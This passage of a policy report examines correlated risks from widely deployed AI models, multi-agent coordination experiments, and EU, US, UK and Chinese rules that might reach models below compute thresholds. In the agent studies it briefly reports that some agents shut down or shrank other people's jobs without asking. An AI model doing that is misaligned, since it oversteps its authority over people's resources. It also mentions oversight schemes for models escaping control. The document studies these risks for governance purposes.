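The agents' records suggest diffusion of responsibility, the psychological effect in which each bystander leaves it to someone else to call an ambulance. Programmers in the teams finished their own parts but were less likely to run the whole program on real data. When they found that it missed sick patients, they were less likely to fix it. On average across the models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. After Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. The same behaviour explained much less of the gap in the news task.

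Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the finished system's safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code.

All five models came from Anthropic, and none was small. On the sepsis task, the two less capable models had the smallest gaps, so those results give no reason to think that weaker models have larger gaps. The news results show no such pattern. Neither task shows how a team of 8-billion-parameter models would behave.

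### Agents that serve different people

The sepsis team had a common goal, but Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that each served a different person and drew on the same limited resource. In 77 scenarios, they compared these agents with a single coordinator acting for everyone.

In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could send messages and 7% if they couldn't. Larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. Some GPT and Qwen agents instead often shut down or shrank other people's jobs without asking.

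In other scenarios, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one person had a request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message reached it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failures and blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured 73% of requests, compared with 46% when rerun without the block.

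Separate agents don't have to do worse than a coordinator. In scenarios about urgent appointments at a full clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for a coordinator without those instructions. A coordinator's failure would also affect everyone at once, a drawback the experiments did not measure.

Paliskara and colleagues used scenarios to show that capable agents can coordinate badly. They tested five large models and no small ones, so their results don't show whether cheaper agents would coordinate badly more often.

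### A freight market run by agents

Agents can affect one another without communicating, because each agent's choice changes the prices and capacity available to the others. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated this in a market for road freight. On each of 30 days, 50 agents each had a load to send. Each agent saw the price, capacity, speciality and customer rating of 20 carriers and ranked its top three. The load went to the highest-ranked carrier with room for it. If all three were full, the load was not sent and the shipper bore the cost of the delay.

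The agents' choices converged on the first day, when the three most popular carriers received an average of 79% of first choices. In one run, a single carrier received 37 of the 50 first choices that day. In a given market, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured the same carrier.

Prices and capacity limits then spread the agents across more carriers. Each day, a carrier's price changed by a tenth of the percentage gap between demand and its capacity, so a carrier with requests for three times its capacity raised its price by 20%. Full carriers also turned loads away, which sent shippers to their second and third choices. New carriers without ratings got work this way and earned ratings close to their true reliability. In the first five runs, the top three carriers' share of recent first choices settled at about 42%, compared with 18% if agents had chosen at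 random.

Capacity seems to have mattered more than price. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond at a fifth of the normal speed, the early favourite lost customers more slowly but ended the month with a similar share. Showing agents the carriers' true reliability instead of customer ratings made no detectable difference to concentration. The correction was incomplete in some of the ten runs, where the top three carriers kept more than 60% of first choices. It also came with higher prices, with the average nearly doubling in the first five runs.

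Using a mixture of the three companies' models had no clear effect, as would be expected if the models tend to choose the same carrier, although five runs may be too few to detect a modest effect. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity worked much better, cutting the top three carriers' share from 46% to 29% and doubling the shippers' average gain.

The study tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are cheap models of the kind a company might use for routine bookings. Like Luna, they may or may not fall below a given threshold. The study was a simulation, so unreliable carriers lost no real loads.

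Warning AI agents about crowding can also make it worse. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents received a routing tip and chose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes per journey and the people averaged 44.

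Identical agents with identical information may need a reason to choose differently. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tried giving each of nine agents its own number. Groups using GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three sizes, then completed an average of 7.25 jobs out of eight, up from 6. When all nine agents got the same number, the average fell to 5.12. Agents using Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, all made the same choice whatever numbers they received.

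## What existing rules reach below the thresholds

Models below a compute threshold are still subject to the law. A company that uses cheap agents to rank job applicants or settle claims must obey rules on discrimination, privacy and consumer protection, and in the EU the developer of the underlying model usually has duties too. But nearly all of these rules deal with one model, one product or one decision at a time.

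### Duties on every general-purpose model in the EU

Article 53 of the AI Act sets the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary. Providers must also give companies that build on the model the information they need to meet their own legal duties.

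A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence needs only the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, the licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model, and the provider must publish the parameters and describe the model's architecture and use. Many open-weight models don't qualify. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence is not open-source if it makes very large companies ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licence does. Most Qwen models have a standard open-source licence without this condition. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk under the AI Act.

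The exemption makes sense for facts that anyone can find in the published files, but less sense for faults the developer knows about. A developer may have learned in testing that its model confuses similar drug names, and a pharmacy chain could not discover that by inspecting the model's 8 billion parameters.

Even without the exemption, Article 53 does not require providers to run safety tests, report incidents or count the products that contain their model. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

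The Commission has started to enforce these duties. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions, so the rest apparently concerned the duties all providers share.

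### Rules for high-risk uses

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply regardless of how much compute a model took to train. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data, test its accuracy, keep logs, make human oversight possible and report serious incidents.

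Most of these duties do not apply yet. The rules for Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The European Parliament's research service reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

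Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A CV-sorting tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. Article 111, which contains the exemption, does not specify whether replacing the tool's base model would count as a significant change.

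Enforcement will depend largely on national authorities, and many countries have been slow to prepare. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that only eight member states had told the Commission their contact point for supervising AI products by March 2026. The deadline was August 2025.

Older laws apply in the meantime. EU directives prohibit discrimination in hiring, and the General Data Protection Regulation restricts important decisions made entirely by machine. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a software company that scores CVs.

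Many everyday uses will stay outside the high-risk rules even after 2027. The call-centre model that writes up customer calls is not on the high-risk list, and neither is a pharmacy's chat assistant, unless it counts as a medical device. Hacker and colleagues make the same point about chatbots that give false information. Customers must be told that they are talking to a machine, but this does not ensure that the advice is correct.

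Someone injured by the pharmacy assistant may have a claim under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive also lets them sue the maker of a defective component, who could be the developer of a base model. It does not cover open-source software developed outside commercial activity, or purely financial losses such as the $100 call-centre errors.

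### How the Commission can designate a smaller model

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model can come under the stricter rules for systemic risk in two ways. The first is by having "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The second is designation by the Commission, which can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, that a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the first group. The Act sets no minimum compute for designation.

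The Annex XIII criteria, listed in Better Regulation's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), begin with the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute. Later criteria cover the kinds of input and output a model handles, its test results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. In an answer about AI agents, the European Commission writes that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". A cheap model that runs large numbers of agents could therefore be designated even if its training used little compute.

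The last two criteria concern use. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the annex presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The other is the number of registered end users. Reaching 10,000 business users satisfies only one criterion, and the Commission still has to weigh the other criteria.

Counting registered users works for a model that its developer hosts, because each customer has an account. Companies can often download an open-weight model without registering with its developer, so a model used in thousands of products might have hardly any registered business users. The Commission could still find that such a model has a high impact, but it would have to prove this without the presumption.

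As of early December 2026, no model below 10^25 FLOP was publicly known to have been designated as having systemic risk. The European Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, according to its *Article 52* page, so a designation should eventually become public. But the Commission gave designation low priority. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document that postponed work on the designation criteria.

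Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected the 10^25 threshold to matter more than a presumption should, because the AI Office cannot assess every general-purpose model. The Office also relies on what companies tell it. An open letter from November, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), urged the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including claims about compute.

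### Whether a less advanced model can pose systemic risk under the Act

Even if the Commission had more staff, the Act's definition of systemic risk might prevent it from designating a small model. Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it is "specific to" high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

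Hacker and colleagues argue that a model needs both high-impact capabilities and a systemic risk in this sense. Otherwise, a leading model with near-perfect safeguards would face the stricter rules although it posed no such risk. They set out three ways to read "specific to":

- **By type of risk:** The most advanced models must pose a kind of risk that weaker models do not. This would exclude a great deal, since older models can already help with cyberattacks and disinformation.
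- **By level of risk:** Weaker models may pose the same kind of risk, but the probability and severity of harm must together be significantly higher in the most advanced models.
- **By presence of the ability:** The risk must come from an ability that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models have it too. Ordinary text generation would be enough, so false information and large-scale discrimination could qualify.

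They would prefer the broad reading, based on whether a model has an ability, but conclude that the reading based on the level of risk prevails. That reading fits the Act's definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity, and the statement in a recital (an explanatory passage in the law's preamble) that systemic risks grow with capabilities. The Commission's guidelines also treat high-impact capabilities as something only the most advanced models have.

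On this reading, a risk can be large without being systemic. Hacker and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 gave false information at a rate of 40%, against 29% for GPT-4. If each false statement does the same damage, GPT-4 poses less risk, so the risk is not specific to advanced models. They acknowledge that a better model's mistakes may be more convincing, but they see only a "narrow road" to treating false information as a systemic risk.

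They are more confident that large-scale discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk. The evidence on whether larger models are more biased is mixed, but they argue that people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. That argument is uncertain for open-weight models, where small models are downloaded most but large ones process the most text. Even if it is right, it makes discrimination a systemic risk of the most advanced models and does not bring an 8-billion-parameter model under the rules.

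Tying the definition to the most advanced models also creates what Hacker and colleagues call a "moving target problem". Suppose the Commission designates one of the world's best models, and a thousand companies build it into their products. Two years later, much better models exist, but the companies still use the old one for the same work. The risk has not changed, yet the model no longer matches the most advanced ones and could lose its classification. Under Article 52, its provider can request a reassessment after six months if there are new reasons, and the arrival of stronger models might be one. The problem is less severe for models above 10^25 FLOP, because the presumption based on their training compute remains.

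The best argument against this narrow view is that, under the designation rule, a model can qualify through equivalent capabilities *or* an equivalent impact. If a model always needed leading capabilities, there would be little reason to mention impact separately or to count business users. A recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces uses the same wording and lists the number of business and end users among the criteria. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact". Its examples of these risks include harmful discrimination and disinformation at scale.

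This seems a strong enough basis for the Commission to try to designate a widely used model below the threshold. The designation might not survive a challenge, because the provider could argue that the definition in Article 3(65) still requires a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The Commission's explanation does not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice could settle the question.

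Winning that dispute might not be enough to deal with shared errors. A designated provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, so it could make the same argument about any particular risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It mentions discrimination only among the wider matters that providers should consider. If many firms use a model to sort CVs, its developer could test it thoroughly for help with nerve agents but pay little attention to which applicants it rejects.

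### What American frontier laws leave to other law

Caputo describes frontier rules as a layer on top of laws for particular sectors, such as housing and consumer protection. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fit that description because they deal with very severe harm from a few developers' models. They leave discrimination, defective products and unfair business practices to other laws, which apply regardless of training compute.

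Federal law prohibits employers from discriminating by race, sex, religion, age or disability, among other grounds. An employer can break the law unintentionally by using a test that screens out far more members of one group than another, unless it has a good business reason for the test. President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give such cases low priority, but rejected applicants can still sue. An applicant whom every employer rejects because of an odd CV layout usually has no claim unless the layout is linked to a protected characteristic.

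A lawsuit against the software company Workday shows how discrimination law could reach a supplier that many employers share. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. In July 2024, a federal judge allowed Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. In a case like this, a court can examine many employers' decisions together, but only after people have been harmed. The defendant is also the seller of the hiring software, not the developer of any model inside it.

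Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to obtain an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, and to publish a summary. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races, but it does not check whether other tools reject the same people.

Consumer law can reach narrow systems that no compute threshold would cover. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, because its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. In a product liability case, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a mother could sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death on the theory that its app was defective. These laws work best when the harm is serious and traceable. Few people would sue over a $100 error in a call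 record, or even know that an AI model had made it, though a class action could combine many such claims.

Sector regulators come closest to addressing correlated risk. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator told banks to consider the combined risk from all their models, including the risk that shared data or assumptions could make several fail at once. But the guidance covered only the models within each bank, and did not require banks to find out whether their competitors used the same ones.

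### China's rules for services offered to the public

China regulates general-purpose AI without a compute threshold. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, whatever the size of the model.

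The Chinese authorities also expect public applications to display the name and registration number of the registered model they use. That would help a customer whose supplier no longer knows which base model its product uses. However, the assessments largely concern political and social control of content, and the measures exempt organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A hiring tool that only a company's own recruiters use could therefore be exempt.

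### One model in hundreds of recruitment products

Suppose a company trains a model with 11 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^24 FLOP, and releases it in 2026 under a genuine open-source licence. Four hundred software companies fine-tune it to rank job applicants, and 50,000 employers use the resulting products. The table shows the main duties once the EU's high-risk rules apply to new products in December 2027.

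| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Copyright policy and training summary; written agreements with makers of high-risk products | No transparency report on this model under SB 53 |
| Recruitment software company | Risk management, data checks, accuracy tests, logs and incident reports for its own product | Possible liability for discrimination as the employers' agent |
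| Private employer | Human oversight, monitoring and notice to applicants | Liability for discrimination in its own hiring; bias audit in New York City |
| Public employer | The same, plus an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights | Liability for discrimination in its own hiring |

The written agreements required by the amended Article 25 could help. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's maker on the information and technical help it will provide. Open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. It is unclear how such agreements would work for a model that anyone can download, since its developer may not know that the 400 companies exist.

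The software companies and the employers are unlikely to look beyond the systems they sell or use. The software companies' fine-tuning is far too small to make them providers of new general-purpose models, so each has to examine only the system it sells. The fundamental rights assessment covers a deployer's own use of a system. As Uuk reports, only certain deployers have to carry one out, and ordinary private employers are not among them.

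Suppose each company reports that its product wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants, and a regulator considers that acceptable. As with the banks that share a lending model, the reports would be the same whether the products wrongly rejected different people or all rejected the same ones.

Regulators could discover the connection, but the law divides supervision among them. The AI Office supervises the model, many AI systems made by the developer of the general-purpose model inside them, and systems built into very large online platforms. Other companies make these 400 products, so national authorities would supervise most of them, and each authority might see only a few complaints. The technical documentation for a high-risk system should describe any pre-trained model inside it, but the system's entry in the EU's register does not have to name that model.

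The Commission might try to designate the model because of its reach. The 400 software companies fall well short of 10,000 registered business users, and it is uncertain whether the 50,000 employers would count, since they are customers of the software companies and may never have heard of the developer. If the Commission designated the model anyway, the developer would have to assess the model's systemic risks but could still argue that the repeated rejections were not one of them.

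National authorities and the Commission can also propose joint investigations of high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in several countries. They could ask all 400 companies which base model each one uses and test the products on the same CVs, but no EU or US rule requires them or anyone else to do so.

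## Oversight based on reach, use and dependence

A regulator looking for the shared fault in the 400 recruitment products would need to know which products contain the model, how many decisions they make and what their customers would do without them. Compute thresholds don't provide this information. Financial regulators already collect some of it about cloud companies, and researchers have suggested ways to collect more.

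### Counting users, customers and run-time compute

A reach-based trigger would place stricter duties on the provider of any model with enough users or business customers, however little compute its training took. The EU uses such a trigger for very large online platforms, set at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hacker and colleagues point out that an old platform stays under those rules for as long as people use it, which avoids the moving target problem in the AI Act.

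They would change the AI Act's definition of systemic risk so that it no longer depends on how advanced a model is. Legislators could still limit the extra duties to models above a certain compute level or test score, or to companies above a certain size, to spare small firms or save regulators' time. But the law would describe this limit as a practical choice and would no longer imply that other models are safe.

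The number of business customers is a reasonable guide to correlated risk, because each customer may build a separate product with the same flaw. It is a poorer guide to aggregate risk, since a bakery that asks a model for recipes counts as much as an insurer that uses it to settle 10,000 claims a day. A regulator could count only customers in fields such as hiring, lending and health care, but providers would then have to find out what each customer does.

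A provider that hosts its model can easily count its customers, but open-weight models have no customer accounts to count. A regulator could estimate their use with a survey instead. If it asked a random sample of 500 employers which model their hiring software used, and 60 named the same one, that model's share would be about 12%, give or take 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to trigger oversight, but many employers wouldn't know which model their software uses.

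Another possible trigger is the compute a model uses when it runs, about two operations per parameter for each token. If an 8-billion-parameter model writes up 50 million calls a day, at 3,000 tokens a call, it uses about 9 × 10^23 operations a year, slightly more than its training took. Llama 3.1 405B would use that much in about a week on the same calls. A run-time compute trigger would apply to the large model long before the small one, even if both made the same number of mistakes. A trigger based on the number of tokens or decisions would avoid this bias.

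Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, consider monitoring by the cloud companies that rent out computing power. These companies could verify their customers' identities, scan some activity for signs of misuse and look for unusual bursts of computing. The researchers suggest combining these signals, so that a suspicious request together with a burst of computing could justify inspecting specific logs, unless the activity fits a verified customer's normal business. They also list serious obstacles, including privacy law, contracts and cost.

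Such monitoring is designed to catch misuse, so it would not flag the call-centre model, which has an honest customer, harmless content and steady use. For models like this, cloud companies could report how many customers run each published model and how many tokens it processes, without reading any text. These totals would not include models that companies run on their own machines.

### Supervising suppliers that many firms depend on

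Financial regulators faced a similar problem when banks moved their systems to a few cloud companies. The EU and the UK now supervise some of these suppliers directly.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities use these registers to identify critical suppliers. The authorities consider how a large failure at a supplier would affect financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions and how easily they could replace it. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies as critical, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). The authorities can examine these suppliers' governance and risk management,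 and the suppliers pay fees for this supervision.

The UK calls such suppliers critical third parties. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) explains that the Treasury can designate a supplier only if it thinks a failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of firms that use them. Each decision takes about six months. The Treasury designates the company, not a single service, so an AI developer would not need a new designation for every model it released.

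Designated suppliers must carry out resilience tests and regular self-assessments, Tech Monitor reports. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the three regulators that share the supervision, says on its page *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* that banks and insurers remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers.

Parliament created the UK regime in 2023, but the first four designations, all of cloud providers, took effect only in July 2026. By then an outage at Amazon Web Services had disrupted Lloyds and Halifax, according to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*. In January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee had called for major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

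*Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that five more designations in November brought the UK total to nine. None of the UK's nine or the EU's 19 is a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The EU total was still 19 when the UK made its first designations, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*.

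The Bank of England and the FCA both told the Treasury Committee that the regime could cover AI providers, according to a letter in the committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* inquiry. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that the two regulators also found third-party AI in 53% of financial firms' "high-materiality" systems. Banks often get AI models through a cloud company, so existing designations may cover part of this supply. But the regulators oversee only the services of a designated company that they consider systemic.

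Designating AI developers would help with outages but less with shared mistakes. Both regimes mainly address whether a service keeps running, and a credit-scoring model can keep running while wrongly rejecting the same borrowers at 40 banks. To address such errors, regulators would have to treat widespread wrong answers as a form of disruption and ask suppliers for tests of accuracy as well as reliability.

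Open-weight models are also easy to miss. A bank that downloads one and runs it on its own computers may have no service contract to enter in its DORA register. Regulators could require firms to name the base model behind each important system, whether or not they pay for the model.

### Critical suppliers outside finance

The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would apply a similar approach to essential services such as energy and transport. It provides for designating critical suppliers and would let regulators recover their own costs, which would ease the strain on small agencies. In February 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan said that size was an imperfect proxy for risk and that the designation powers could cover smaller suppliers, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth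 sitting) Debate* (2026).

In October the UK government proposed new powers to inspect AI companies and make developers test their models. In an opinion article critical of the proposal, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that an open-weight developer could become a critical supplier if an energy company built on its model. The rules would then cover even a very small model. However, the UK would find it hard to enforce the rules against a foreign developer that has no contract with the energy company and earns nothing from it.

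Smith also cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. If more rules led to more delays, British companies could lose access to useful models, including those that help them find security flaws.

### Recording which base model a product uses

Any rule based on dependence works badly if companies don't know which models they depend on. The dental clinic in the earlier example had only about a 50% chance of learning the name of its booking system's base model, because the name had an 80% chance of being passed on at each of three hand-offs. If a legal duty raised the chance at each hand-off to 98%, the clinic would have a 94% chance of learning the name.

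Every company that sells or publishes a derivative would have to keep the record. It could give the base model's name and version, the supplier, and a hash of the model's files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. Fine-tuning and compression therefore change the hash, so each company would have to record both the hash of the model it started from and the hash of its own version.

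If someone found a flaw, the developer could publish a notice with the affected model's hash. Each company would check its records and warn its customers within a set time, so the clinic would learn of the flaw even if it had never heard of the base model. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes a similar approach to ordinary software by requiring manufacturers to list the main components in their products.

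This would take fairly little work. If it took each of the 400 recruitment companies two days a year, the total would be 800 working days, or about four people's work for a year. Getting complete records from volunteers who compress and republish models in their spare time would be harder. The law could instead forbid companies from using a model in a high-risk product unless they know its origin, which would give volunteers who want their models used a reason to keep records.

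Origin records would not reveal every connection between models. A model can pick up a trait from training examples that another model generated, as in the owl experiment, so the records would also have to list major sources of generated training data. They would not help when unrelated models make the same mistake. Notices about security flaws can also help attackers, as the published Firefox fixes could. If possible, developers should have a fix ready before they announce such a flaw.

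### Rules for systems, companies and agents

Goemans and colleagues argue that testing models before release is becoming less informative. One reason is that people can add abilities later, for example by giving a model restricted data. Another is that wide use can lead to monoculture and cascading failures. They suggest cloud monitoring and oversight of systems, companies and agents.

System governance would impose duties on a company whose product can do much more than the model inside it. Google's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown software flaw. The company that builds such a system is best placed to test it. But Goemans and colleagues would not ask most makers of legal assistants or customer-service agents to do more than existing law requires, because those products don't extend what AI can do. The 400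 recruitment companies would therefore probably have no new duties, although their products share a fault.

Under entity governance, regulators would examine how a whole company manages risk, including its safety committees and internal reporting channels. Stricter versions would require companies to register or get a licence. Entity governance could work for a developer that hosts a popular model. According to the paper, it works less well for open-weight models, where responsibility is spread among many organisations. It could also favour established companies, or lead companies to complete the required paperwork without managing risk any better.

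Agent governance comes closest to addressing the problems of delegation. It would limit what agents can access, give each one an identifier, set rules for how they communicate and test them in groups. If identifiers named the base model as well as the agent's owner, a market operator could see whether one model was causing crowding like that in the simulated freight market. The operator would still need a way to reduce the crowding, such as showing agents how much capacity each carrier has left.

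The paper acknowledges the objection that these measures are premature and would spread regulators' resources thinly, but argues that governments should prepare before tests of individual models stop working. That is a good reason to study the options, but the paper doesn't set thresholds or estimate costs, so it can't show which one a small regulator should try first.

### Pooling incident reports

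Small errors like those of the call-centre model can form a pattern that appears only when someone combines many companies' records.

Suppose each of the twelve pharmacy chains normally gets five complaints a month about wrong advice, and a fault in their shared model adds four more at each chain. A chain that averages five complaints would get nine or more by chance in about 7% of months, so no single chain would have much reason for alarm. Together, the twelve would have 108 complaints instead of the usual 60, which would almost never happen by chance.

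The reports have to name the base model. Otherwise, a regulator might pool the twelve chains with 200 unaffected ones. The 48 extra complaints would then be added to the usual 1,060, and a total that high would again occur by chance in about 7% of months.

Companies that use AI for certain decisions would have to report the figures. Reporting all 5,000 daily call-centre errors separately would overwhelm a small agency, so companies could send monthly totals by type of error and base model. The main weakness is that a company can report only the mistakes it notices. Honest companies may also look worse than careless ones, which is why aviation authorities give some protection to pilots who report their own errors.

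Existing reporting rules are no substitute for this kind of oversight. According to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026), the UK government has widened the test for reporting under its cyber bill. But the bill concerns cyber incidents, which do not normally include bad advice from a working model.

### Rehearsing the failure of one model

In January 2026 the UK's financial regulators were not running AI-specific cyber or market stress tests, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026). The Treasury Committee urged them to start. The Bank of England runs exercises in which banks rehearse a sector-wide disruption, and could use the same format for the failure of a widely used model.

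Suppose a regulator tells 20 insurers to act as if a particular model has stopped working. Each must find out whether it uses the model, directly or through a supplier, and if so, carry out its backup plan. If 14 of them plan to switch to the same alternative supplier, which has room for only five new customers, nine will have no service. An inspector who reviewed each plan separately might miss this shortage.

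A second exercise could test whether staff still check the model's work well enough to notice when it is wrong, which an outage exercise can't show. The organisers would add invented claims to each insurer's workload, replace some of the model's answers with wrong ones and measure how long staff took to spot the errors.

Exercises take up staff time at every participating firm, so a regulator could limit them to the few models a sector depends on most. They also test only the failures the organisers have thought of. A firm that does well in an exercise where a model stops for a day may be unprepared for a model that has given slightly wrong answers for a year.

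### An early-warning scheme modelled on bank regulation

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) combines reports, exercises and safety requirements in one scheme. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators added macroprudential rules, which deal with risks that build up across many banks at once. Mehta wants a similar system for AI, starting with the models that leading developers use inside their own companies.

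In the first part of the scheme, developers, independent researchers and government testers would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs that a model was escaping control. A government coordinator would send each report to a specialist group with a response plan. The coordinator would also look for connections between companies, such as the same trick bypassing safeguards at two of them within a short period. To understand these connections, it would track which base models, training data, cloud providers and software tools the companies shared.

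The second part sets safety requirements according to three scores. One estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

score = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach scores run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems. The other scores measure how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure and how many hours experts have spent testing it, with less weight for testers who lack independence or access.

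Mehta gives a hypothetical example of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, with autonomy of 0.7 and reach of 0.15. Its score is about 3.2 × 10^25, below the top tier's threshold of 5 × 10^25. But the developer has not fully disclosed what the model can do, so the coordinator uses the upper estimates of 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the score to 6.4 × 10^25, which puts the model in the top tier. Testers have spent 1,680 hours on it, but these count as only 588 after weighting, short of the 1,000 required. The developer must therefore restrict the model's network access, stop expanding its use and arrange independent tests.

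Mehta leaves publicly released products for a later phase because internal models are often the most capable and the least regulated, and their developers can still control them. The scheme would need several changes to cover small, widely used models.

The damage score would first have to replace training compute with a measure of what is at stake, such as the number of important decisions the model makes and the typical harm from a wrong one. Currently, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with 7 × 10^23 operations could never score above 7 × 10^23, even with the maximum values for autonomy and reach, and the example's top tier starts at about 70 times that score.

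If the coordinator used the highest plausible estimate of reach for an open-weight model, it would penalise the developer for not disclosing facts the developer doesn't have. The coordinator would need surveys, supplier registers or origin records instead.

Some duties would have to move from the developer to the companies that use the model, because only they can disconnect their own copies or stop using them for certain decisions. Required testing would need to include joint tests that put the same questions to several products. Mehta would tighten the rules when the leading models improve quickly. For smaller models, rapid growth in one model's share of a sector might be a better signal.

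Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. Auditors cannot check a model's autonomy as they check a bank's accounts, and there is no equivalent of central bank lending for a failed AI system. Developers might manipulate their scores, as banks did with their own estimates of risk, and a government could misuse the information it collected. Mehta suggests standard scoring rules, outside audits and legal limits on how officials use the reports. No regulator has tried the scheme, and the paper's figures are illustrative.

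### Fallbacks and second suppliers

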